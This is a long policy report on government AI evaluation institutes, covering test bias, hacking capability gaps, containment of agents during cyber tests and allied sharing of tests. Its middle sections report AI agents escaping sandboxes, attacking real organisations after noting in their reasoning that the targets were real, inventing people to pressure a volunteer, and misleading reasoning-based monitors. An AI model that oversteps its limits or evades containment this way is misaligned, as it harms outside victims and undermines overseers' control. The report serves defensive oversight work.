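CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which has told it to help American AI dominate, so it has a reason to find Chinese models backward and unsafe. NIST's announcement of the 2025 results, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, reads partly like a warning to customers. A writer in Just Security would use such evidence in a policy that includes "direct action to degrade China's AI developers".

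A biased tester could pick the tests after seeing the scores, or install the rival's model badly. CAISI committed to its tests for DeepSeek V4 Pro beforehand and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check the installation. The private tests are easier to suspect because outsiders can't rerun them. But keeping them private also stops developers from training on the questions, which could explain why DeepSeek's model did relatively worse on them.

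The safeguard comparisons deserve more caution. CAISI ran American models with their companies' filters and GLM-5.2 without added filters. Users who download GLM-5.2 get it that way, but customers of Z.ai's online service may see more refusals. The objection also applies more to the finding about Communist Party narratives than to a hacking score, because someone has to decide which statements are inaccurate.

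Other testers support the main finding on ability. Using its own tasks, AISI agreed with CAISI that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6. Britain is an American ally, but it has no leading model to promote. CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese developers, including that DeepSeek's costs were lower and that every publicly known hijacking attack it tried on GLM-5.2 failed. The remaining bias may be in which models CAISI chooses to assess. The assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 use American models for comparison, so readers get a detailed account of the Chinese models' weaknesses but no matching reports on the American ones.

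### How far open-weight models trail

AISI measures the gap between open and closed models by finding the older closed model that an open one matches, then counting the months between their releases. The open model GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026. On narrow hacking tasks it matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and on simulated networks it matched Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI therefore estimates a gap of 4 to 7 months. The earlier estimate of 6 to 10 months came from internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025.

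The research group Epoch AI got a different answer. Its *Open-weight models* includes an estimate from 16 October that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind closed models on hacking. For general ability, Epoch AI had found an average gap of four months since January 2026. The estimates from Epoch AI and AISI overlap, and they do not show that the gap has started to widen again, because the two groups used different tests and models.

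The measured gap between Chinese and American models in hacking ability can almost disappear, depending on the test. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, which tests the harder task of building a working attack, against 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. These are the developer's own figures.

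The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on timing, because closed models improve in jumps and the gap looks shorter just before a jump than just after. AISI matched GLM-5.2 with models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest advances AISI had seen. It declined to predict whether open models would repeat those advances. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in July, three months after Mythos Preview's release, but in only one of ten attempts.

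The estimate also depends on how much effort the testers put in. AISI did not tune its setup for the open models and thinks it probably underrated them slightly. Attackers can tune a downloaded model for as long as they like.

Measuring the delay in months also leaves out price. At the developers' advertised rates, one run of The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for what one Opus run costs. Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

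## Keeping AI agents contained during tests

To measure how well a model can hack, testers switch off its safeguards, give it tools and tell it to break into something. They also want the test to resemble a real attack. Criminals download software, look up recent flaws and open online accounts, so a model tested without internet access may do worse than it would if a criminal used it. But if the model is online, a mistake by the testers can lead it to attack a real company. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all disclosed that agents under test had acted against real organisations or people.

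### The incidents of summer 2026

Testers usually run an agent in a *sandbox*, a computing environment meant to be cut off from everything else. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of one during a hacking test and entered Hugging Face's systems. According to The Indian Express, the models obtained the answers to the test there. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

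Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what it found:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It took login details and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs of this test, the model wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but continued the attack.
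- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package in a public registry. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

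In these cases the models did not have to break out. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in tests built by a contractor, Irregular, left the connection open. The two victims that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. OpenAI and Meta had incidents in tests run by the same contractor, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, so weaknesses at one supplier exposed outsiders to three developers' models.

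AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, covers 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. AISI had turned on internet access so that agents could download tools. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test's limits, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press a volunteer into approving it, but the volunteer refused. One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same task, and later agents used accounts and files it had left behind.

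AISI found no resulting harm, but said that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told The Indian Express that AISI "caught it and stopped it quickly". AISI did end the runs within about an hour of the alert on 28 July, but the unsanctioned activity had started on 25 July. The alert came from the institute's general security monitoring because nobody had set up a system to watch the test itself.

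### Blaming the set-up or the model

Anthropic at first considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's training. In a later assessment, it revised that view and attributed the incidents to recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and edited what it saw to check whether it had mistaken the internet for a simulation. Stronger signs that the targets were real made it more likely to mention possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it usually continued the attack when researchers reran it from the same situation.

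The experiments also show that better instructions help but do not prevent all unsanctioned actions. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so a clear list of permitted targets is worth including. But according to OpenAI (2026), AISI's prompt had already named several systems as off limits, though it did not explain how the agents could use the internet. AISI also found unsanctioned actions in some runs where the agent had all the instructions it needed to solve the task properly. Testers therefore need a barrier that works even when the model ignores the rules.

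Monitoring has a similar weakness if it relies too much on the model's own explanations. In Anthropic's tests, a new monitor that reads models' written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

### Why the average rate misleads

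Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about 2 per 100,000. At that rate, a programme of 10,000 runs would average about 0.2 incidents and have roughly a one-in-five chance of at least one. The three incidents involved six runs, so about 4 in every 100,000 runs were part of an incident.

In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. That is less than 1 incident per 100 million transcripts, but this rate is a poor guide to how often incidents happen in hacking tests, because the wider search also covered a great deal of other work.

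The risk is concentrated in the runs where an agent can reach the internet. Anthropic has not published how many of its 141,006 runs had a live connection. All 122 of AISI's runs did, and agents went out of bounds in 10 of them (8%). Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). If 100 of the 10,000 runs in a programme had open internet access, agents would go out of bounds in about eight of those 100 at AISI's overall rate. At the average rate from Anthropic's search, there would be 0.2 incidents in the whole programme.

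The two rates are not directly comparable because Anthropic counted successful intrusions, while AISI also counted failed attempts. AISI's runs also influenced one another, and some had faulty prompts that made the task seem impossible within the rules. AISI's 8% rate points to a risk in one kind of test, but it is a poor predictor of the rate in others.

Newer models can also do things that older ones couldn't, so a sandbox that held an older model may not hold its successors. On 1 December AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with much stronger defences than its earlier ones. Two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the target systems in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The successful models devised new techniques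 and built some of their own tools. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, yet a set-up error still gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

Models' tendency to break limits also changes between versions, sometimes for the better. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But AISI reported in September that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without authorization more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

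Public disclosures may also omit some cases. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### What AISI and Anthropic changed

AISI stopped all related tests on 28 July. Later that day it disabled access to the models for all users and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Eastern Eye reports that AISI halted some testing programmes, suspended further tests of Mythos and informed the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator.

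In its August report, AISI promised to make staff justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default, and to add the controls on what agents can reach that it already used in all its other evaluations. It was also introducing live monitoring that can block an action, and extra checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. On 1 October, AISI published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained. It kept testing new models in the meantime, as its September results on GPT-6 Astra show.

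Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models for several weeks and its own tests briefly, then resumed both by 31 August. According to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*, the company's new monitor blocks an agent that tries to escape or unexpectedly gets online, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also requires outside testers to use a hardened sandbox without internet access, have the model look for holes in the sandbox under close supervision before the test, monitor continuously and check whether the task is possible. If Anthropic applies the same terms to AISI, the institute will no longer be able to test the company's unreleased models online, whatever its reasons.

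### OpenAI's pauses and its new rules

After the July incident, OpenAI paused *reinforcement learning* (training in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In mid-August its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also attributes the delay to early evidence that Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability.

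OpenAI moved risky work into stronger sandboxes and designed its networks so that one breach would not be enough to reach the internet. It also required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. When the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams, who must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

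These rules failed an early test. On 20 September an agent that was supposed to be offline reached an outside chatbot during training and sent it 18 requests for help with its task. The automatic stop did not work, and staff ended the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and restarted training on 1 October.

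Since then OpenAI has kept its frontier training off the live internet. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that models practise on a large stored copy of web pages, and that the company considers live access unnecessary for "most evaluation" too. OpenAI also had its own agents attack the new system, and they found further ways out, which it says it has fixed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before it goes to customers. The company now also writes *safety cases*, structured arguments that a particular use of a model is safe. The safety case for the September run had assumed that the model couldn't get online and that monitoring would catch it if it did, so safety cases need testing as much as the sandbox does.

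### Conditions for starting, stopping and disclosing a test

An institute could turn these failures into a checklist. Most of the conditions below follow steps that AISI or the companies have taken or proposed, but the rehearsed stop and the published count of online runs go beyond those steps.

| Stage | Condition | What went wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Someone has tried every route from the test machines to the internet | Anthropic and Irregular thought the tests were offline |
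| Start | A named person has approved any internet access, limited to listed sites | AISI allowed open access by default |
| Start | A tester has solved the task within its rules | Agents with no apparent solution looked for targets elsewhere |
| Start | The prompt lists permitted targets, and no fictional name belongs to a real organisation | Opus 4.7 attacked the fictional company's real namesake |
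| Start | Staff have rehearsed the emergency stop | OpenAI's automatic stop failed in September |
| Stop | Any unexpected outside contact ends the run, whatever the agent's reasoning says | Mythos 5's reasoning would have misled a monitor |
| Stop | Staff pause the activity if they can't clear a serious alert in 30 minutes | OpenAI's September run continued for two and a half hours |
| Stop | Staff halt related runs and remove anything the agent left online | Later agents used an earlier agent's accounts at AISI |
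| Disclose | The tester tells victims, the developer and the cyber agency as soon as it can identify them | Victims of Anthropic's tests had not noticed the intrusions |
| Disclose | The tester publishes the number of runs, how many were online and any later corrections | Anthropic's first count missed an incident |
| Disclose | An outside reviewer gets the transcripts and can interview staff | Anthropic's first explanation relied too much on what its models said they believed |

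The conditions for disclosure need deadlines, and an institute that wants developers to report incidents quickly should report its own at least as quickly. Anthropic identified its three incidents on 24 July and began telling the victims on Monday 27 July. AISI discovered its incident on 28 July but did not tell OpenAI about GPT-5.6 Sol's part in it until 3 August, the day before both organisations published.

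### What a sealed test loses

A sealed test can underestimate a model that would have found a useful tool or a newly published flaw online. Testers can partly correct for this by installing common tools beforehand, storing copies of technical websites or allowing downloads from a short list of addresses. The underestimate may also shrink as models improve, since the best ones in the Zero Energy test could build or repair tools themselves.

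It is harder to replace a test of how an agent behaves when it knows its target is real. In the simulated replication, Anthropic's newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was a simulation. Because they were correct, the result may not predict what they would do on the real internet. Testers can't safely find out by letting the agents attack real companies.

Complete physical separation would be expensive. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said it would require research teams at data centres around the world and questioned whether the extra security was worth it, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*. An institute that tests a few models at a time has a smaller problem than a developer that trains them, but still has to pay for monitoring and for staff who can respond at night.

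For most hacking tests, the lower risk of a sealed test is worth the lost realism. Its score is still useful if officials know it may be too low, because they can allow for that when deciding how much protection a model needs. The companies and volunteers whom an escaped agent attacks never agreed to take part and can do little to prepare. Testers should reserve internet access for questions they can't answer offline, and allow it only through a connection that blocks everything except the sites they need.

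### The European Commission's inquiries

CNA reported that European regulators were in talks with Anthropic and OpenAI by the end of August. By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

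The Next Web reported that some lawyers argue the AI Act does not cover these tests because it exempts research. The argument is strongest for a model the developer has never released, such as Anthropic's research model. It is weaker for a model already on sale in Europe when the incident happened, because the developer already had to manage that model's risks. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could demand safeguards for the version customers use but would have no power under the Act over an unreleased version that the developer tests with its safeguards off.

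## Sharing methods, results and model access with allies

An institute that tests models alone is limited by its own staff's skills and by the access it can negotiate. Allies can divide the work, but test software is much easier to share than access to unreleased models. Institutes already publish such software for anyone to use. Unreleased models are so sensitive that in September 2026 the White House asked two American companies to withhold theirs from AISI, CAISI's regular partner in joint tests.

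### Four things allies can share

*Test software* gives a model its tasks, records what the model does and scores the result. It contains no weapons knowledge and works with almost any model, so an institute reveals little by publishing it.

*Test questions and protocols* are harder to share because they lose value once developers can train models on them. Readers can also learn from questions about weapons which steps matter. Canada's institute has argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about their aims and methods. It would still withhold hacking and weapons datasets and details of successful jailbreaks, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

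*Results* concern a particular company's product. A detailed account of a jailbreak helps attackers until the developer fixes the flaw, and the testers may have relied on confidential information that the developer gave to only one government. Results can also reveal official secrets. If testers graded a model's answers against classified knowledge of real weapons, the grades reveal some of that knowledge.

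*Models* are the hardest to share because they don't belong to the institute. The developer has to agree and, in practice, so does its government. An ally that receives the unprotected model, rather than just a test result showing how dangerous it is, can use it to look for flaws in other countries' software.

### The International Network

The main forum for this sharing is the International Network, whose members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It first met in San Francisco on 20 November 2024, and was then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. On the same day, NIST announced TRAINS, the American taskforce for national security testing. Network members compare methods, mostly on public tests, while the American agencies in TRAINS test for weapons risks among themselves.

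The members changed the group's mandate and name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. The group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The official reason was a new focus on the science of testing. The new name also suited the British and American institutes, which had both dropped "safety" from their names that year.

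Britain coordinates the Network in 2026, but the United States strongly influences its guidance. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting and said that the consensus reached there reflected many of its own efforts. It also promised to "advocate for U.S. interests" in later discussions.

### The joint testing exercises

Members have published three joint exercises, which they ran to study how to test models rather than to judge whether a particular model was safe.

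| Exercise | Led by | Models | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics; reading comprehension; a multilingual test in 14 languages |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, UK | Mistral Large; Gemma 2 (27B) | Harmful requests in ten languages; two sets of hacking tests |
| July 2025 | Singapore (fraud and data leaks); UK (hacking) | Two unnamed models in each part | Agent tasks in nine languages; 119 hacking tasks |

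The first exercise shows most clearly that the same test can give different results when different teams run it. The three lead countries gave Llama, an open-weight model from Meta, the same school mathematics problems (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Each team showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, but the scores they recorded differed by more than five percentage points. Singapore recorded the lowest, 89.9%.

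The teams then compared their code and logs. They found that their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways and set different limits on how much it could write. After they corrected this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, close to the American score of 96.4%. Britain's was 94.8%. The testers' software had caused the original gap, so the gap was not evidence about the model's mathematical ability.

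The scores also differed on the reading test, this time because the teams prompted the model differently, not because of a mistake. The American team wrote detailed instructions and had the model reason before answering, while the other two gave it basic instructions. The model scored 82.7 out of 100 in the American test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in Britain's. The American figure is a better measure of how well the model can perform, while the British one may be closer to what a casual user would get. If a government restricted every model that scored above 80, the choice of instructions would determine whether the rule applied to Llama.

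In the second exercise, members translated about 6,000 prompts to see whether safeguards held in different languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that automated grading made the results look fairly similar across languages, but human reviewers disagreed with the grader in several languages, especially those with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. The reviewers also disagreed with each other about which answers were acceptable, even with detailed marking guides.

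For the hacking tests, Britain ran Mistral Large on 40 challenges from Cybench, a public benchmark, and on 13,000 prompts from a French one. Japan and South Korea supplied translations. This time the members agreed on their prompts and software beforehand, which made the logs quicker to review.

The third exercise moved from testing chatbots to testing agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes 156 tasks in each language. In some, the user asked for something plainly harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the request was innocent but a file contained a hidden malicious instruction. The two models behaved safely in about 46% and 23% of tasks on average. Technical failures on innocent tasks also counted against them, so the low scores partly reflect limited ability.

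Two AI graders and a group of human reviewers marked the same work. Depending on the language, one grader disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. The AI graders were usually more lenient than the humans. In one case, a grader treated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless.

In the hacking tests, Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two open models on Cybench and on Intercode, an easier set of 79 tasks. They agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt, then changed one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark affected success rates far more than any setting did. The better model succeeded in roughly two-thirds of its attempts on Intercode and a tenth on Cybench.

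Doubling the token limit barely helped either model, but AISI later found that higher limits make newer models look considerably more capable. Raising the *temperature*, a setting that makes a model's answers more random, hurt Model E but had little effect on Model F. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the same work, reports the temperature results the other way round, so the full report is the better source for this detail.

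### Who runs the tests

Joint testing does not automatically give every member the ability to test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) traces each institute's role through all three exercises and finds that the lead institutes always ran the models. Australia, France, South Korea and the EU AI Office also ran some tests, but Kenya and Canada have no documented runs.

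Kenya's part grew from marking and analysing answers in Kiswahili in the second exercise to writing ten new fraud tasks, with the tools they needed, in the third. Singapore ran those tasks and scored them with its own instruments. Canada is a rich country, so money alone doesn't explain the division of work, and the documents do not show whether either institute wanted a larger role. But an institute that has only done translation and marking may be unable to repeat the test when a new model appears.

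Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of each exercise. This would cost more and take longer, but more countries could then test models themselves. They also point out that the AI graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the people best placed to notice those errors had the least control over the graders.

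The latest known published exercise dates from July 2025. The United States did not take part, although the testers used CAISI's version of Cybench.

### Inspect and other shared tools

AISI released Inspect, its testing software, as open source in April 2024 and added a collection of dozens of ready-made tests that November. An evaluator supplies the tasks, the instructions and tools for the model, and a way of scoring the answers. Inspect sends the tasks to the model, runs the model's tools and saves a log of each step. Evaluators can swap in another model and leave everything else unchanged.

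The logs are probably the most useful part for allies. If two institutes report different scores, each can open the other's log and find the message where the runs diverged. Without a common format, each would first have to work out how the other's software recorded its runs. In the second exercise, members in several countries analysed the hacking results in Inspect after Britain ran the tests.

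Singapore has a similar tool called Moonshot and used it for the fraud and data-leak tasks. The first exercise used both Moonshot and Inspect, partly to test how well the two tools worked together. AISI also contributed HiBayES, a statistical tool that separates the effect of a setting, such as temperature, from differences between tasks and models.

If two institutes use the same faulty scoring code, their results will agree and both will be wrong. The teams in the first exercise noticed their problem with reading answers because they had set up the test separately and got different scores. Allies should therefore use the same software for routine comparisons but occasionally have a second team build an important test from scratch.

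### The February 2026 statement

Members published the conclusions of the San Diego meeting in February 2026, in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed on eight points:

- Decide what a test is for before designing it.
- Explain the methods well enough for others to repeat the work.
- Match the set-up to the question, which may concern a model's best performance or its ordinary use.
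- Check the quality of results, for instance by reading transcripts, even when money is short.
- Report each evaluation separately.
- Make the main findings clear to non-specialists.
- Give uncertainty estimates and make the test resemble real use.
- Consider different languages and cultures.

Few evaluators would object to any of these. The members were less sure whether every test should start from a *risk model*, a theory of how what it measures could lead to harm. Some outside evaluators work this way, but many public benchmarks measure a general ability that isn't tied to a particular harm. The members also left open what to prioritize when resources are limited, how to test a whole AI system instead of only the model inside it, and how much freedom a standard report template should allow.

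Their remaining question, what evaluators should share and withhold, matters most for security. Under the statement, evaluators should let others repeat their work, but a full account of a dangerous test could help an attacker. Canada's proposal to withhold the sensitive datasets protects the public, though outsiders must then take the result on trust. Two governments could avoid this problem by exchanging the withheld material privately.

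In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It builds on draft guidance from NIST and gives detailed advice on choosing, running and debugging automatically graded tests. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, and studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task. These matter most to AISI and CAISI's security work, so allies who want to compare results from tests on a simulated company network still have to settle many of the rules themselves. The members plan to pay particular attention to agents next.

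### Reproducing a test in two countries

Suppose two institutes give the same open-weight model the same 40 hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each. The first records 160 successes in 400 attempts (40%), and the second records 140 (35%). They want to know whether the gap is due to chance.

A quick calculation might treat all 400 attempts as independent, each with a success rate of about 40%. Two institutes with identical set-ups could then differ by almost seven percentage points by chance (the 95% range), so a five-point gap would look unremarkable.

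But the institutes used the same tasks. Suppose the model reliably solves 12 of them, never solves 20, and solves the other eight about half the time. Chance then affects only 80 of each institute's 400 attempts. The standard deviation is √(80 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 4.5 successes, for each institute, and √(4.5² + 4.5²), or about 6.3, for the difference between them. Identical set-ups would usually produce a gap of no more than about 12 successes, or three percentage points. The real gap is 20, so the set-ups probably differed.

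The range would be wider with more unpredictable tasks. In the July 2025 exercise, each model solved about half of the Intercode tasks on some attempts but not on others. The institutes therefore need to exchange results for each task as well as the overall score.

A gap tells them about the thing they meant to compare only if they fixed everything else beforehand:

| What to fix | Details to agree | What can happen otherwise |
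|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact weights, any compression, and the company or machine running the model | Two hosts can run the same model with different abilities |
| Prompts | Full wording, language and worked examples | Different prompting helped to spread the 2024 reading scores over nearly ten points |
| Tools | Programs the agent may use, and any internet access | Removing a Python tool raised one model's token use on Intercode about 120-fold |
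| Attempts | Number per task, token limit, temperature, and whether one success is enough | Different output limits contributed to the 2024 gap in mathematics |
| Scoring | Code that reads answers, AI grader, and treatment of refusals and cheating | Different ways of reading answers also contributed to that gap |

If two institutes still get different results for the same model, say 40% and 35%, the easiest check is for each to score the other's saved logs. If the second institute's logs score 40% under the first one's scoring code, the difference comes from the scoring. If they still score 35%, it comes from how each institute ran the model. The institutes can then compare how often the model hit the token limit and, if necessary, rerun some tasks, changing one setting at a time.

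Allies do not always need to use identical prompts. NAAIMES recommends always using the same scoring, but accepts that models may need different instructions when the aim is to find the best each can do. Testers should develop those instructions on one set of tasks and report the score on another, so that they don't tune the prompts to the final test. As a rule of thumb, 20% to 30% of the tasks go into the final set. With only 40 hacking tasks, that leaves 8 to 12, too few for a precise score. Allies could pool their private tasks, but they would then have to trust one another to keep the questions secret.

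### Agreements between pairs of countries

Pairs of countries have shared more than the full Network has. In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test advanced models jointly, share research and model access, and exchange staff, according to UK AISI. The next month UK AISI announced an office in San Francisco, partly to work more closely with its American partner. The two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their releases in late 2024.

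The partnership has continued through changes of government in both countries and the renaming of both institutes. AISI and CAISI wrote a joint paper on how to analyse test logs, and in July 2026 they published their joint assessment of Kimi K3. That test was easier to arrange than the ones in 2024 because Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so they didn't need its developer's permission. The test shows that they still share methods and results, but not that either could give the other an unreleased model.

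Britain also has partnerships that do not involve the United States. In February 2024 AISI agreed to work on AI safety research with Inria, France's national institute for digital science, and by May it had announced a partnership with Canada's institute. If Britain lost its American access, it could still develop tests with these partners and run them on open-weight models, but the partnerships could not replace access to unreleased models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

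### What intelligence ties add

Britain and the United States also share intelligence through the Five Eyes, an alliance with Australia, Canada and New Zealand. Its members have staff with security clearances and secure networks. They label documents with the countries allowed to see them, and a country that receives a secret normally asks the country that supplied it before passing it on.

Testers could use these arrangements to share classified knowledge of attackers and weapons. The Network's work is much less secret. Every page of its 2026 guide is marked OFFICIAL, the lowest of Britain's three security classifications.

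Sharing only within the Five Eyes excludes six of the Network's ten members: the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. Singapore helped lead all three joint exercises. The EU AI Office can order a developer to fix a model, but it may never receive a warning shared only among the five countries. Intelligence rules can also delay publication, because AISI would need American consent to release a finding that relied on American secrets.

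A group of five English-speaking governments would also lose coverage of other languages. In the second exercise, Kenya's analysis of Kiswahili answers found that models gave partial instructions for harmful acts alongside a disclaimer. The five governments might not think to look for this.

### The dispute over British access

Early access to American models gave British ministers information they could use quickly. The week after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the UK government cited AISI's test in an open letter warning business leaders about cyberattacks. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords in June that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, before their release.

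By September, AISI no longer had access to every leading model. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that it had not received Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had said that no organisation outside the United States had access, according to The Indian Express. De Zoete added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release and still got early access to some of the most capable models.

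On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that a British official had confirmed the request to Bloomberg. The White House and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*.

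A senior American official told Politico that the administration wanted to secure US systems before the companies shared the models with partners. This makes some sense, because each additional holder of a model that is good at hacking makes a leak more likely. AISI had also failed to contain agents during its own tests in July, although the official did not give that as a reason. Putting American testers first would not necessarily deny Britain early access, since AISI could receive a model after the US review but before the model's release.

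The request still had drawbacks for both countries. British hospitals and banks use much of the same software as American ones, so British defenders would lose time to prepare. The United States would lose a second opinion from an institute with a larger budget than CAISI's. Second opinions matter because, as the first joint exercise showed, one team's set-up can easily distort a score. An ally that sees only the American results also cannot check them. The request, as reported, lasted until the US review was over, so AISI had no date to plan around.

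It also came at an awkward time for Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, who was in New York that week promoting AISI for a leading role in international AI safety. British officials played down the effect and said they were working closely with Washington.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). That month Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, but he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon. His statement was weak evidence that the dispute was over, because the reported request had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google.

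Better evidence came in November, when Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that AISI had tested the model behind Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release. AISI's results of 1 December also included OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, but they do not establish that AISI had that model before its release. So by early December, Britain was again getting early access to at least some of the models at the centre of the dispute.

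No measure made public since then would prevent another interruption. Britain could ask for a written timetable that lets American agencies test first but guarantees AISI a minimum number of days to test before release. The timetable would bind the companies only if they agreed to it, but it would help AISI plan and make a refusal easier to spot.

At the end of November Burnham offered AISI's expertise to other countries, and 10 Downing Street promised that the institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to sign an AI safety agreement that November, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. AISI can lend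 its staff and software to other countries, but it can't give them access to American companies' unreleased models.

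## Acting on the results

When a test result is worrying, the developer can fix the model, let defenders use it first, or hold back the release. Officials can press for any of these, and they decide how much of their own findings to publish. The developer usually makes the final decision about its product, but in June 2026 the US government forced one company to take two models off the market.

### The possible responses

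| Response | Case for it | Main cost | Who can choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
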